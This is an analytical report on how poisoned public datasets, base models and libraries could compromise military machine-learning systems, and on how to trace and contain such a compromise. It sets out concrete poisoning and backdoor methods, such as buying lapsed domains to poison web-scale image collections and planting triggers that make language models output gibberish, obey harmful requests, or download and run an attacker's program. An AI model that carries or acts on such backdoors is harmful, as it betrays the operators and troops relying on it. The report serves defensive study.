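# Poisoned shared datasets and base models in military machine learning: how a compromise spreads and how to trace and contain it

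## What military machine-learning systems share and how it can be poisoned

Data poisoning is the deliberate alteration of training data to change what a machine-learning model learns. An attacker may not need to break into a military network to poison a military system, because much of what goes into the system comes from outside. Developers start from public image collections, models that universities and companies have already trained, and free software that thousands of outside contributors have written. Each of these is a shared component, meaning a dataset, pretrained model or software library on which many separate systems depend. The systems that developers build from a shared component, directly or through intermediate models, are its downstream systems, and tampering with the component can affect all of them.

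Armed forces increasingly rely on machine-learning systems. *The Data Is the Target* (Bresnick and Probasco, 2026) reports that the US military uses the Maven Smart System for tasks that include targeting decisions in the conflict with Iran, and that Russia, China and Israel are also adopting AI decision-support systems. It argues that heavy reliance on data lets adversaries use data corruption as a military strategy.

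### How developers train and adapt a model

The models at issue here are mostly neural networks. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input, such as an image, into an output, such as a probability for each of several classes. The result depends on the network's weights, which are numbers that set how strongly each step of the calculation influences the next. A network for recognising images has millions of them, and nobody writes them by hand. Developers find them by training: they supply examples with labels, a program measures the gap between the network's output and the label, and the program then nudges the weights in the direction that shrinks the gap. It does this over and over. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, the paper that introduced backdoors in neural networks, write the aim as

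Θ* = arg min Σᵢ L( F(xᵢ; Θ), zᵢ )

Here xᵢ is a training image, zᵢ its label, F the network, Θ its weights and L the loss function, which measures the gap between the network's output and the label. Training looks for the weights Θ* that make the total loss as small as possible. The formula uses whatever label the dataset records, so training fits the weights to a false label as readily as to a correct one.

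Training a model from scratch takes a great deal of labelled data and, as Gu and colleagues noted, often weeks of computation. Most developers therefore take a base model, which has already been trained on broad data, and fine-tune it by continuing the training on a smaller dataset for their own task. This works because many layers of an image network respond to edges and simple shapes, which are useful for almost any picture. A developer may retrain only the last few layers and finish in a few hours on a single graphics processor. The other layers then keep the original publisher's exact weights.

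### Datasets, pretrained models and libraries

*Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021), a policy brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides shared components into three kinds.

Datasets are the most familiar shared resource. ImageNet, long the standard collection of labelled photographs, held over 14 million images in more than 20,000 categories when Lohn wrote, all labelled by hand. Few teams have the resources to repeat that work, so teams start with ImageNet and add only the data their own application needs. Similar public collections exist for driving scenes and overhead imagery.

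Pretrained models save computation as well as data. Lohn sees their real value in how well they transfer to new tasks, because a developer with modest skill and a small budget can adapt one instead of designing and training a network from scratch.

Software libraries supply the code that prepares data, sets up a network and adjusts its weights. Lohn gives the example of Google Translate, whose engineers found in 2016 that they could replace 500,000 lines of code with 500. Those 500 lines relied on TensorFlow, a library of 2.5 million lines. In early 2021, programmers downloaded TensorFlow about four million times a month from one distribution site. Libraries also include popular datasets and pretrained models, so a team that thinks it is using one shared component may be using several.

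Military developers borrow datasets and models for the same reasons as everyone else, and also because labelled pictures of military equipment are scarce. Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDetect*, a study from the Dutch research organisation TNO, had to collect and annotate their own images of military vehicles because so few datasets were available. They write that the use of open datasets and pretrained models is now spreading to military work, since building detectors without them is very slow and "sometimes outright impossible". Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, writes that defence and intelligence agencies frequently fine-tune public models, which would carry a poisoned base model into classified work.

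Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) judge it impractical for any single organisation to vet its outside datasets and models fully. Their paper, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, is the final report of a research programme that IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, ran on hidden backdoors.

### What poisoning does to a model

NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classifies poisoning by the attacker's goal. Lohn gives a simple example in which a data collector relabels a picture of a fighter jet as "passenger jet". A model trained on the altered label will be more likely to classify that fighter as a passenger jet. Small variations on this attack have quite different effects.

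If the collector scrambles labels at random across the whole dataset, the model gets worse at everything. NIST calls this availability poisoning. The attack may require a large share of false labels, and it usually shows up in ordinary performance figures, so a competent buyer would probably reject the model.

If the collector relabels only one type of fighter, the model may work well on every other aircraft and fail on that one. This is targeted poisoning, which causes errors on inputs the attacker has chosen. NIST calls it "subpopulation poisoning" when, as here, it affects a whole group of inputs. A tester can still find the fault if the test set contains enough pictures of that fighter. Lohn concedes that plain relabelling may be too easy to spot, and points to a subtler demonstration known as "poison frogs", in which researchers left every label correct but made tiny changes to pictures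 of frogs, and the resulting model mistook planes for frogs. NIST calls poisoning that leaves the labels unchanged "clean-label poisoning".

Now suppose the collector relabels only the fighters with a certain marking on the wing. The model learns to recognise fighters correctly, but also that the marking means "passenger jet". This is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger. Its attack success rate is the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker intended, and clean accuracy is the model's accuracy on inputs without the trigger.

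An object detector must locate objects as well as name them, so an attacker can make it fail in more ways than a simple classifier. Liezenga and colleagues list wrong labels, misplaced bounding boxes, large numbers of false detections and no detection at all. Hershkovitz warns that in military use the results could include missed enemy forces and false identifications that lead troops to fire on their own side.

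### Why a backdoored model can pass its tests

The training formula largely explains why a poisoned model can pass a buyer's tests. When an attacker adds triggered images with false labels to an otherwise clean dataset, the sum in the formula splits into one part over the clean images and one over the triggered ones. The two parts hardly conflict, because the network can use the trigger to tell the two kinds of image apart, and a network with spare capacity can fit both. A buyer's validation set, the labelled examples held back for testing, contains only clean images, so it measures only the first part of the sum.

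Gu and colleagues tested this on a detector for US street signs that they trained on 8,612 images. They made three backdoored versions, each with a different trigger about the size of a Post-it note, and designed each to classify stop signs bearing its trigger as speed-limit signs.

| Trigger | Average clean accuracy | Clean accuracy on speed-limit signs | Triggered stop signs read as speed limits |
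|---|---|---|---|
| None (honest model) | 90.0% | 88.3% | not applicable |
| Yellow square | 89.3% | 82.9% | 90.3% |
| Picture of a bomb | 87.1% | 76.3% | 94.2% |
| Picture of a flower | 90.2% | 84.7% | 93.7% |

The version with the flower trigger has higher average clean accuracy, the figure usually used for acceptance, than the unpoisoned model. But accuracy on speed-limit signs (third column) fell in all three versions, by 12 percentage points in the worst case. Some of that drop may be due to chance because the dataset is so small. A tester with an unpoisoned copy for comparison might have noticed it, but buyers seldom have one.

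The researchers then stuck a real yellow Post-it note on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The backdoored detector labelled it a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence. Inside the network, they found groups of neurons, the network's small computing units, that became active only when the trigger was present, which is why these neurons did so little harm to accuracy on clean images.

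A sticker can also fool a network that nobody has tampered with. Researchers search for a pattern that exploits mistakes the network already makes, and the result is called an adversarial example. With a backdoor, the attacker picks the pattern first and trains the network to respond to it, so the pattern can be almost anything. Hershkovitz's account of a sticker on a stop sign conflates the two. The difference matters to an investigator because a detector's failure when someone holds up a strange patch does not by itself prove that anyone poisoned the detector.

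### The example detector

An invented system will serve as the running example from here on. A defence ministry wants software that finds and classifies vehicles in video from its drones. Its contractor builds the detector in four layers:

1. An open-source framework, the library that loads the images, runs the training and later runs the finished detector.
2. A public image model, which a university or company trained on everyday photographs. This is the base model.
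3. A public overhead-image dataset, with boxes drawn around vehicles and buildings. The contractor fine-tunes the base model on it, since everyday photographs seldom show a lorry from above.
4. Military imagery, a smaller and restricted set of drone pictures that the ministry's own analysts have labelled. The contractor uses it for a last round of fine-tuning, to add classes that the public data lack.

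The ministry controls only the fourth layer. Even if it secures that imagery and vets everyone who handles it, outsiders can still alter the detector it receives by tampering with another layer.

Suppose someone has planted a backdoor in the public image model. The contractor downloads the file, and so do a navy's ship-recognition team, a border agency and a crop-survey company. The attacker doesn't need to know that any of them exist. They all start from the same weights, so each may inherit the backdoor, though it may not survive their own fine-tuning. Hershkovitz calls this a "one-to-many" compromise.

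The other layers spread a compromise in different ways. Teams that use a poisoned overhead-image dataset each train their own model on its pictures and labels, so the models learn the false association separately, perhaps some more strongly than others. An altered framework runs the attacker's code wherever anyone installs it, and it could change images before they reach a sound model. The military imagery may also be shared, on a smaller scale, if the ministry lends it to several programmes or to an ally.

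An investigator needs the detector's lineage, the record of every dataset, model and library it descends from, to know which of these routes apply. Shared lineage can also undermine redundancy. The ministry might buy a second detector from another contractor as a check on the first, but if both descend from the same public image model, both may miss the same marked vehicle at the same time. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which supposedly independent parts fail for the same reason.

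The trigger would most likely be a physical object. Liezenga and colleagues doubt that an enemy could insert digital noise into a well-defended military camera feed, but an enemy could attach a printed patch to its own tank or building for a drone to see as it flies over.

### What has happened outside the laboratory

As of December 2026, no adversary is publicly confirmed to have compromised a fielded military system through a poisoned dataset, base model or machine-learning library.

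Surveys of the field support that reading. Reese and colleagues report that most disclosed cases are academic proofs of concept, and that tests of models in public repositories have found no coordinated attack on a widely deployed system. They add that this does not guarantee safety. Hershkovitz argues that data poisoning is "no longer a hypothetical vulnerability", but none of the four representative cases Hershkovitz gives involves a fielded military system. Two were real events. Users taught Microsoft's Tay chatbot to misbehave in 2016, and the Russian-linked Pravda network has seeded Wikipedia and other open sources with material that language models may absorb. The other two were research demonstrations, one on Wikipedia and the LAION image collection and one on models that set doses of the blood thinner warfarin.

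In the published experiment closest to the example detector, Liezenga and colleagues adapted a known patch-based backdoor attack to their military-vehicle images. The attack worked, but only after they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, so they doubted it was practical. Their dataset was small and not very varied, and other experiments have needed far less poisoned data, so the result is weak evidence about larger systems.

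Officials and lawyers take the threat seriously, although neither source cited here describes an actual attack. A US Army official told Breaking Defense (2024) that the consequences of poisoned data and trojans, another name for backdoors, are much greater in military uses. The Lieber Institute's *Data Poisoning as a Covert Weapon* (2025) proposes that the United States poison its adversaries' military AI.

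It is unclear how reassuring the lack of recorded compromises should be. A government that discovered one would have strong reasons to keep it quiet, and an undiscovered one would leave no record. Hershkovitz points out that a trigger may depend on conditions that arise only in war, such as a pattern on enemy vehicles or a type of radio interference, so years of routine peacetime evaluation would never set it off. However, real attacks may be harder than laboratory ones, because laboratory attackers usually know or control a good deal about how the victim trains its model, while a real attacker may have to guess.

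Ordinary software offers a firmer precedent. Lohn recounts that in 2016 an undergraduate uploaded code packages under names that resembled popular ones, so that programmers who mistyped a name would download them by mistake. The packages reached 23 US government accounts and two US military ones. No machine-learning model was involved, but the student got into military accounts through a public download site, where the example detector's contractor would also get its framework.

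## Tracing what a system is built from

A ministry cannot tell whether a poisoned component has reached one of its systems until it knows what that system was built from. Such systems often contain a good deal of outside material, though the public evidence is much more complete for some than for others.

### How far armed forces depend on shared components

The best documented system is the Maven Smart System, the US targeting platform. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes software from the data company Palantir that puts many streams of intelligence on one map. US Central Command's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer-vision models find possible targets in satellite and drone video, and analysts check the labels. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which has handled production of those models,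 reports in *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* that its Maven work has generated millions of data labels. CSIS names no base model or public dataset behind the vision models, so its account is not enough to trace what they were built from.

More is public about Maven's language models, which answer questions and draft text. Palantir obtains them from AI companies. For the first years that Maven used language models, its only one was Anthropic's Claude, because Anthropic was the first such company to put its models on classified networks. CSIS estimates that Maven has roughly 80,000 users. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026) quotes the Pentagon's AI chief as saying that Maven replaced "six, eight, ten" systems. A fault in Claude could have reached all of those users at once, and they would have had fewer other systems to check Claude against.

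The Pentagon has since dropped Claude, after a dispute over contract terms, not any known tampering. Emil Michael, its technology chief, said in September 2026 that about 90% of classified work had moved to other models and that Maven had moved months earlier (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He called relying on one model a mistake and said Maven's users now had ChatGPT and Grok. In October, Palantir's technology chief said the replacement was complete (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Later that month, Toh and Mullins (2026) were still unsure in *The Pentagon Has a Big Tech Problem* whether the Pentagon had found an adequate substitute.

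GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for unclassified work, is open to more than 3 million military and civilian staff and contractors. An opinion article, *The Pentagon's AI Rush Is Creating a Security Weakness* (2026), reports that more than 1.7 million people have used it. The portal started in December 2025 with Google's Gemini, and the Pentagon added ChatGPT Mil and Grok for Government on August 31, 2026. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that all three models are cleared for sensitive unclassified data. The models are adapted versions of commercial products, so a flaw in the underlying commercial model could also affect the military version.

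China's military researchers have built on open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some of them at the Chinese army's Academy of Military Science, had adapted Meta's Llama into a military assistant called ChatBIT. Meta replied that its licence forbade military use, but a licence does little to stop someone who already has the weights. By October 2025 Reuters had found DeepSeek, a Chinese family of open-weight models, in army tenders.

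Drone developers in Ukraine have adapted YOLO, a family of open-source object detectors small enough to run on board. The standard YOLO weights are trained on COCO, a public collection of everyday photographs. Makers seldom publish which version a particular drone carries, so the general dependence on YOLO is clearer than the origin of any one drone's model.

Defence agencies can publish shared components as well as use them. The Pentagon's innovation unit and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency backed xView, a public dataset of satellite imagery that Lam, Kuzma and colleagues described in a 2018 paper of the same name. It contains more than a million labelled objects in 60 classes across 1,400 square kilometres, and it remains a common starting point for building models that detect objects in overhead imagery.

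### Drawing a lineage

An investigator can draw a lineage as a graph. Each component is a node, and each edge is an arrow from a product to something that went into it. The investigator starts with the exact file that runs on the drone, lists everything its makers built it from, then does the same for each item on the list until they can trace no further. Where nobody knows what a component was built from, the graph should show a node marked "unknown". Otherwise, a later reader will think the lineage is complete.

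If P(v) is the set of components that went directly into v, the full set of its ancestors is

A(v) = P(v) ∪ ⋃ A(u), for every u in P(v)

A(v) contains the direct ingredients of system v, the ingredients of those ingredients, and so on back. If component c is found to be bad, the systems to examine are those with c in A(v). If a ministry buys two detectors x and y to check each other, the overlap A(x) ∩ A(y) lists the components that could cause both to fail together. An empty overlap is reassuring only if both graphs are reasonably complete. An edge shows only a possible route, since a backdoor in an ancestor may not have survived later training.

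The investigator should record the following for each node:

- **Datasets:** the version, where and when the team obtained it, and a hash of every file. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file's contents. Changing one pixel changes the hash, so matching hashes show that two teams hold the same file.
- **Models:** the exact checkpoint, meaning one saved copy of the weights, with its own hash. A model's name is not enough, because a publisher can replace the file and keep the name.
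- **Libraries:** the version of the framework and of every package it relies on, both on the machine that trained the model and on the one that runs it.
- **Labelling:** the firm or staff who drew the boxes, any subcontractors, and the instructions they followed.
- **Generated data:** any model that wrote captions, made synthetic pictures or suggested labels. It counts as an ancestor even though none of its weights are in the finished system.

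A hash cannot show that a file is sound. If an attacker altered the dataset before its publisher computed the hash, the poisoned version will match the hash for everyone who downloads and checks it.

### AI bills of materials

Software suppliers already list the packages inside a product in a machine-readable file called a software bill of materials. An AI bill of materials extends that list to models and datasets. Two established formats can hold this information. CycloneDX added machine-learning models in 2023, and SPDX, a Linux Foundation standard, added profiles for AI and datasets in 2024. SPDX can record that a model was "trained on" a dataset or is a "descendant of" another model, which are the links needed to trace its lineage. A ministry that collects these files from all its suppliers can search them for a bad component in minutes instead of telephoning every programme office.

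But a bill of materials is a supplier's declaration. The supplier can leave out an upstream dataset or model it doesn't want to disclose, and cannot list one it doesn't know about. Many of the fields are optional, so a valid file may give a model's name and licence but little about its training. It may name a dataset without identifying which pictures the team used after filtering, or who labelled them. It also describes a product at one moment, so it suits a downloaded file better than an online service that the vendor keeps updating.

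Few organisations seem to have even this much. Plexal and GCSCC's *Securing the AI Supply Chain* (2026), from a British innovation company and an Oxford research centre, found that 78% of workshop participants had only limited or partial visibility of their own AI supply chain. The survey had just 18 respondents, from 13 organisations in several industries, including defence. This is weak evidence about armed forces in general, but the respondents were interested enough in the subject to attend a workshop on it.

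### The example detector's lineage

The contractor's description of the example detector covers only its four layers. If an investigator spent a few weeks questioning the suppliers, the fuller lineage might look like this.

| Component | Built from | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| File on the drone | Final detector; conversion tool; run-time framework | Hash and versions, from the contractor |
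| Final detector | Adapted model; military imagery; training framework | Checkpoint hash and training log, from the contractor |
| Adapted model | Public image model; overhead-image dataset; training framework | Checkpoint hash, if the contractor kept the file |
| Public image model | Everyday photographs; publisher's software | Checkpoint hash; a general description of the photographs |
| Everyday photographs | Web pages; labelling firm | Unknown beyond the publisher's description |
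| Overhead-image dataset | Satellite pictures; labelling firm | Version and hash; the firm's name but not its subcontractors |
| Military imagery | Drone video; ministry analysts; label-suggesting tool | Full records, from the ministry |
| Label-suggesting tool | Public image model; tool-maker's own data | Model name, from the tool's manual; data unknown |
| Framework | Several dozen other packages | Versions, from the contractor's installation record |

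The first row matters because the contractor had to convert and compress the detector to fit the drone's processor. Conversion changes the file, so its hash no longer matches the final detector's. Without a record of that step, the ministry cannot show that the file on the drone is the one it tested.

The row for the label-suggesting tool would probably surprise the ministry, which believed it had complete control of the military imagery. Its analysts saved time by correcting boxes that this commercial tool had drawn, and the tool's maker had built it on the same public image model as the detector. That model therefore influences the detector directly through its weights and indirectly through any mistakes in the suggested labels that the analysts missed. If the ministry later replaces the base model but retrains on the old labels, it removes only the direct influence.

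The ministry can now also check how much its backup detector shares with the first. If the second contractor started from a different image model but used the same overhead-image dataset and framework, the two detectors have that dataset, that framework and everything upstream of them as common ancestors. Having both detectors then gives some protection against a backdoored base model, but much less against poisoned overhead images.

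### What defence rules require

US law now covers most of the items in that table, though it stops short of requiring the table itself. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), part of the defence authorisation act passed in December 2025, gave the Pentagon 180 days, until mid-June 2026, to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security that addresses model tampering and supply-chain attacks. It also required a report to Congress by August 31 on current practice, gaps, and the risks of authorised and unauthorised AI software, including models from companies in "foreign countries of concern". The department needs some kind of inventory to report on those software risks.

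U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) goes further into the components than the section before it. It orders a security framework that must cover data poisoning in supply chains, and it defines the technology to include source code, model weights, training methods, the data used in development, and the software used for evaluation. The Pentagon must then write the framework's practices into its contract rules, which would bind any company that develops or hosts such systems for it, including one the size of the example detector's contractor. But the section does not mention a bill of materials and sets no date for finishing the framework. It also requires the Pentagon to weigh security against the drawbacks of slowing AI down.

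It is unclear how much of this will reach contracts, or when. A Lawfare commentary lists AI security among the subjects on which the Pentagon and Congress appear to agree. But section 1513 requires the Pentagon to build on existing schemes such as its cybersecurity certification for contractors, and the Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape* reports that the Pentagon suspended the second phase of that certification scheme in July 2026.

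Two Senate bills would add reporting duties. The U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced in June, lists poisoned training data and unauthorised changes to model checkpoints among the incidents it covers. In October, Gillibrand and Senator Jim Banks proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reports that it would apply, with some further conditions, to companies with AI deals worth $100 million or more. They would have to disclose who can access their model weights, certify at least every 90 days that their information is still accurate, report security incidents such as stolen weights within 72 hours, and report serious model flaws within seven days. The House Armed Services Committee also included an AI incident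 and vulnerability reporting programme in its draft of the fiscal 2027 defence act.

Both Senate bills focus on the suppliers of the largest general-purpose models. Neither would help much with the example detector, because its contractor is too small to be covered by the October bill and does not make a "frontier" model as the June bill defines it. The publisher of the public image model has no contract with the ministry, so no procurement rule binds it directly.

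Britain has approached this through its project teams. JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, applies across a system's life and makes named senior officers answerable for how their parts of the ministry use AI. It is an internal directive, so it binds officials and affects suppliers through the contract terms those officials write. A British team buying the example detector would have to satisfy its chain of command that the detector was dependable, and a lineage would be useful evidence. The American approach should eventually give contractors a more uniform obligation, but until the clauses exist, much depends on what each programme office thinks to ask.

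### Where tracing fails

Even a conscientious supplier can pass on an incomplete lineage, probably most often because an earlier model was never declared. A team downloads a model whose page doesn't name its base model, perhaps because the uploader forgot or wanted the credit, and everyone downstream repeats the omission.

Developers sometimes hide a model's origin deliberately by releasing a copy under a new name. In 2024 a group of Stanford students released Llama3-V, a model for images and text, as their own work. Developers in Beijing then showed that it was a lightly altered copy of their MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5. Part of the evidence was that Llama3-V made the same mistakes as the original and could read ancient Chinese characters from a collection of bamboo slips, an ability the Beijing developers had trained into their model on unpublished data. The students apologised and withdrew the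 model.

That case shows that an investigator can identify a parent model without the supplier's help. Comparing weights often works, since fine-tuning usually changes them only a little and leaves any frozen layers unchanged. Shared odd behaviour is another clue. Comparing hashes would not have worked, because any change to the weights produces a new hash. But the Beijing team knew which model to compare with, while an investigator with an unknown file may have thousands of candidates. The case also shows that an unadvertised behaviour can carry over into a copied model, as a backdoor might.

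Model-written data is harder to trace, because it may pass a trait from one model to another without any visible sign. Cloud, Le and colleagues, in *Subliminal Learning* (2025), gave a language model a fondness for owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which never mentioned owls. They filtered the sequences and trained a second model on them. That model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models. An investigator should therefore note whether a model that generated training data shares an ancestor with the model that learned from it, as the labelling tool and the example detector do. These experiments dealt mainly with language models. With suggested boxes on drone pictures, ordinary wrong labels are the more obvious danger, and whether the boxes could also carry a hidden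 trait is an open question.

Tracing stops at a closed model, whose developer keeps the weights private and sells access. Plexal and GCSCC point out that such services hide how the vendor built the model, what data it relies on and how the vendor updates it. Maven adds a second closed layer, since Palantir owns the platform and the military licenses it. Toh and Mullins argue that renting limits the armed forces' capacity to oversee the models and data pipelines behind their decisions.

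### Are open or closed models easier to vouch for?

Supporters of open weights can argue that such models are easier to investigate. A ministry that has the weights file can hash it, compare it with models suspected of sharing its origin, and examine its inner workings, and nobody outside can alter the stored copy. With a closed model, the buyer has to trust the vendor each time the vendor changes something.

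The Pentagon made a version of that argument about Claude. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that in September 2026 a federal appeals court let the Pentagon exclude Anthropic's models from its supply chain. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion at length, one of the Pentagon's reasons was the company's ability to "alter system guardrails and model weights". Anthropic answered that it had no back door or remote off switch. The majority considered this irrelevant because the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and the Pentagon could not keep using old versions indefinitely. The dissenting judge read the law as covering deceptive sabotage, not openly stated restrictions on use. In August, a court in California had set aside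 a separate designation of Anthropic under a narrower law. The appeals court's ruling concerns a supplier's power over its product and is not evidence that anyone tampered with Claude. The majority's point about new versions seems to apply to any closed vendor. When tracing a system's lineage, this makes each update a new node that the buyer cannot inspect.

The case for closed models rests on accountability. A government can identify a vendor under contract and vet its staff. The vendor can restrict who has access to the weights, and the law can require it to report a breach. By contrast, anybody can upload an open model, and the publisher has no obligation to the people who download it. Most publishers of open-weight models release the weights without the full training dataset, and nobody can reliably recover a poisoned picture from the weights. An open model of unknown origin may therefore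 be harder to vouch for than a closed one from a supplier that keeps good records and shows them to the customer.

Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker (2024) argue in *Mind the Gap* that commercial general-purpose models, whether open or closed, give adversaries more ways to attack the military systems that use them, and that armed forces may need to insulate their AI from such models altogether. Doing so would considerably shorten the chain of datasets and models behind each system. It would also require collecting and labelling far more military data, slow work that pushes developers towards public resources.

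For the example detector, open weights look like the better choice. The model is small enough for the contractor to store and examine, and several of the tests a buyer might later want need access to the weights. The case for open weights is weaker for the large language models on GenAI.mil, where the Pentagon has chosen commercial products and few buyers could examine the weights thoroughly even if they had them. A ministry using such models could still ask the vendor for a fixed version, advance notice of each update, and a hash lodged with a third party. The October Senate bill's 90-day certificates would help with this for the biggest contracts, though they would still depend on the vendor's own account of its model.

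## Checking public training data

A system's lineage shows which public datasets it descends from, but not whether anyone has altered them. To check for alterations, an investigator needs to know how altered data gets into a dataset, because each route leaves different traces. The investigator also needs to know how much altered data an attack requires, because a small amount is harder to find.

### How altered data gets in

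The overhead-image dataset in the example detector's lineage came from a labelling firm whose subcontractors nobody could name, and any of them could have changed the labels. *CIS-BA* (2025) studies an attacker who can edit labels but cannot touch the images or the training, which it treats as the realistic case when a developer outsources annotation and audits the data. The attacker could relabel a vehicle, move its bounding box or delete the box. Auditing the images alone would not reveal these changes, because the images are genuine, but anyone who compares the labels with the images can see the errors.

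Clean-label poisoning is subtler. A network's last layer works with features, a list of numbers that summarises what a picture shows, rather than with pixels. In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks*, Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018) exploited this. They adjusted a picture of a frog until its features nearly matched those of one chosen picture of a plane, though to a person it still looked like an ordinary frog. Training on the adjusted picture teaches the network that pictures with those features are frogs, so it can mistake the chosen plane for a frog.

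The number of altered images needed depended on how much of the network the researchers retrained. When they retrained only the last layer of a public model to tell dogs from fish, one altered image was enough in all 1,099 trials, and overall accuracy fell by only about 0.2% on average. That task was unusually easy to attack because the layer had more weights than there were training images. When they retrained every layer of a smaller network, they needed about 50 altered images to reach success rates of up to 60%. The method causes an error on one particular image, which the attacker must have in advance, so it is poorly suited to drone video, where nobody knows exactly what the camera will record.

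Later research removed some of these limits. *MetaPoison* (2020) reports correctly labelled poison that worked on networks trained from scratch. *Checkerboard* (2026) combines correct labels with a fixed trigger pattern that an attacker can design without a stand-in model or any of the victim's data. A defender can no longer assume that such attacks require much computing power or inside knowledge.

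Some attackers need no connection with the dataset's keeper or its labellers. Many of the largest image collections are lists of web addresses with captions, because republishing the pictures would be expensive and legally risky. Each user downloads the pictures afresh and may not get what the keeper originally saw. Domain names lapse when their owners stop paying, and whoever buys one controls what its old addresses return. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues calculated that an attacker could then have gained control of 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two collections of several hundred million captioned pictures, for $60. They bought some lapsed domains, served no images from them, and over six months counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They also replaced 1,000 images (0.00025%)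 in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it. The attack made the model mislabel a targeted picture 60% of the time.

Carlini and colleagues found a related weakness in datasets that copy a live source at intervals. Wikipedia's volunteers usually undo vandalism quickly, but a periodic snapshot keeps any vandalism present when it is taken, and the timing was predictable enough for someone to make an edit just beforehand. The researchers made no edits themselves, but estimated from past records that an attacker could have altered 6.5% of the articles in a snapshot of English Wikipedia, and between 0.95% and 25.3% in other languages. They expected bans and limits on rapid editing to keep the real figures lower.

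Those prices and percentages date from 2022 and 2023, and some dataset maintainers have since added safeguards. By the paper's 2024 revision, Conceptual Captions 3M and 12M and four LAION collections included hashes of their images, and the most popular download tool could check them. But three newer collections were released without hashes after the attack became public. For Wikipedia, the researchers proposed copying articles in random order or delaying each snapshot long enough to include moderators' corrections. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but the paper reports no change to the snapshots.

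Web pages with comment sections offer another way in. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a planted comment would reach a language model's training data. They detected comments on 3.4% of the pages they sampled from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web that supplies much of that data. In simulations, 71.9% of planted comments survived the conversion of the page to plain text, and 5.5% of those passed the filters that developers use to remove poor material. The product is

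0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about one page in 750. Advertisements, which outsiders also place on other people's pages, did not survive at all. One in 750 is a low yield, but software can post comments in bulk, so the danger depends on how many poisoned pages an attacker needs.

### How many altered examples an attacker needs

Earlier experiments on language models assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Under that assumption, a larger dataset gives some protection because the attacker must poison more samples. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested the assumption and found that it did not hold for the backdoors studied.

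The researchers trained language models of four sizes from scratch, from 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random gibberish, so that a poisoned model would produce nonsense after reading the trigger. They trained 72 models in total, including repeats and extra runs with different amounts of clean text. They measured the attack's success by perplexity, which rises as text becomes less predictable. A rise of 50 meant that the output was noticeably garbled.

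The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models had read over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 250, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. For the 13-billion-weight model, those 250 documents were 0.00016% of the training text. If the attack had required 0.1%, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length. At the yield Graf and colleagues estimated, an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 190,000 web pages to get 250 into a training set, which is feasible with automated software.

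Souly and colleagues saw the same pattern in fine-tuning. They trained an existing model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack's success.

However, the figure of 250 is for a backdoor that produces gibberish, which is simple to teach and which an operator would soon notice. The researchers did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, continued training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

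Experiments suggest that the number of poisoned documents an attacker needs depends heavily on what the attacker wants the model to do. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, trained models to operate a computer through typed commands, and tried to make them download and run an attacker's program when a trigger appeared. They counted a prompt as a success if the model did so at least once in 32 attempts. With about 500,000 poisoned documents, or 0.1% of the training text, their largest model's success rate was 92.7% when the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, but only 10.5% when it was a string of rare characters. With the rare string and 2,500 poisoned documents, ten times as many as Souly and colleagues needed to make models produce gibberish, the success rate was 1.4% in a single run.

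Fine-tuning experiments show that clean data is poor protection against poisoning, though its effect differed between them. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 attempts to plant a hidden action in a language model. None succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up 49% of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The poisoned share of the data had no consistent relation to success. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) describes poisoned examples that taught a model to answer someone called Michael in German. For one model, 100,000 of these examples on their own produced the behaviour at most 4% of the time, yet 500 were enough when mixed with 100,000 clean ones. With so few poisoned examples, adding even more clean data weakened the effect.

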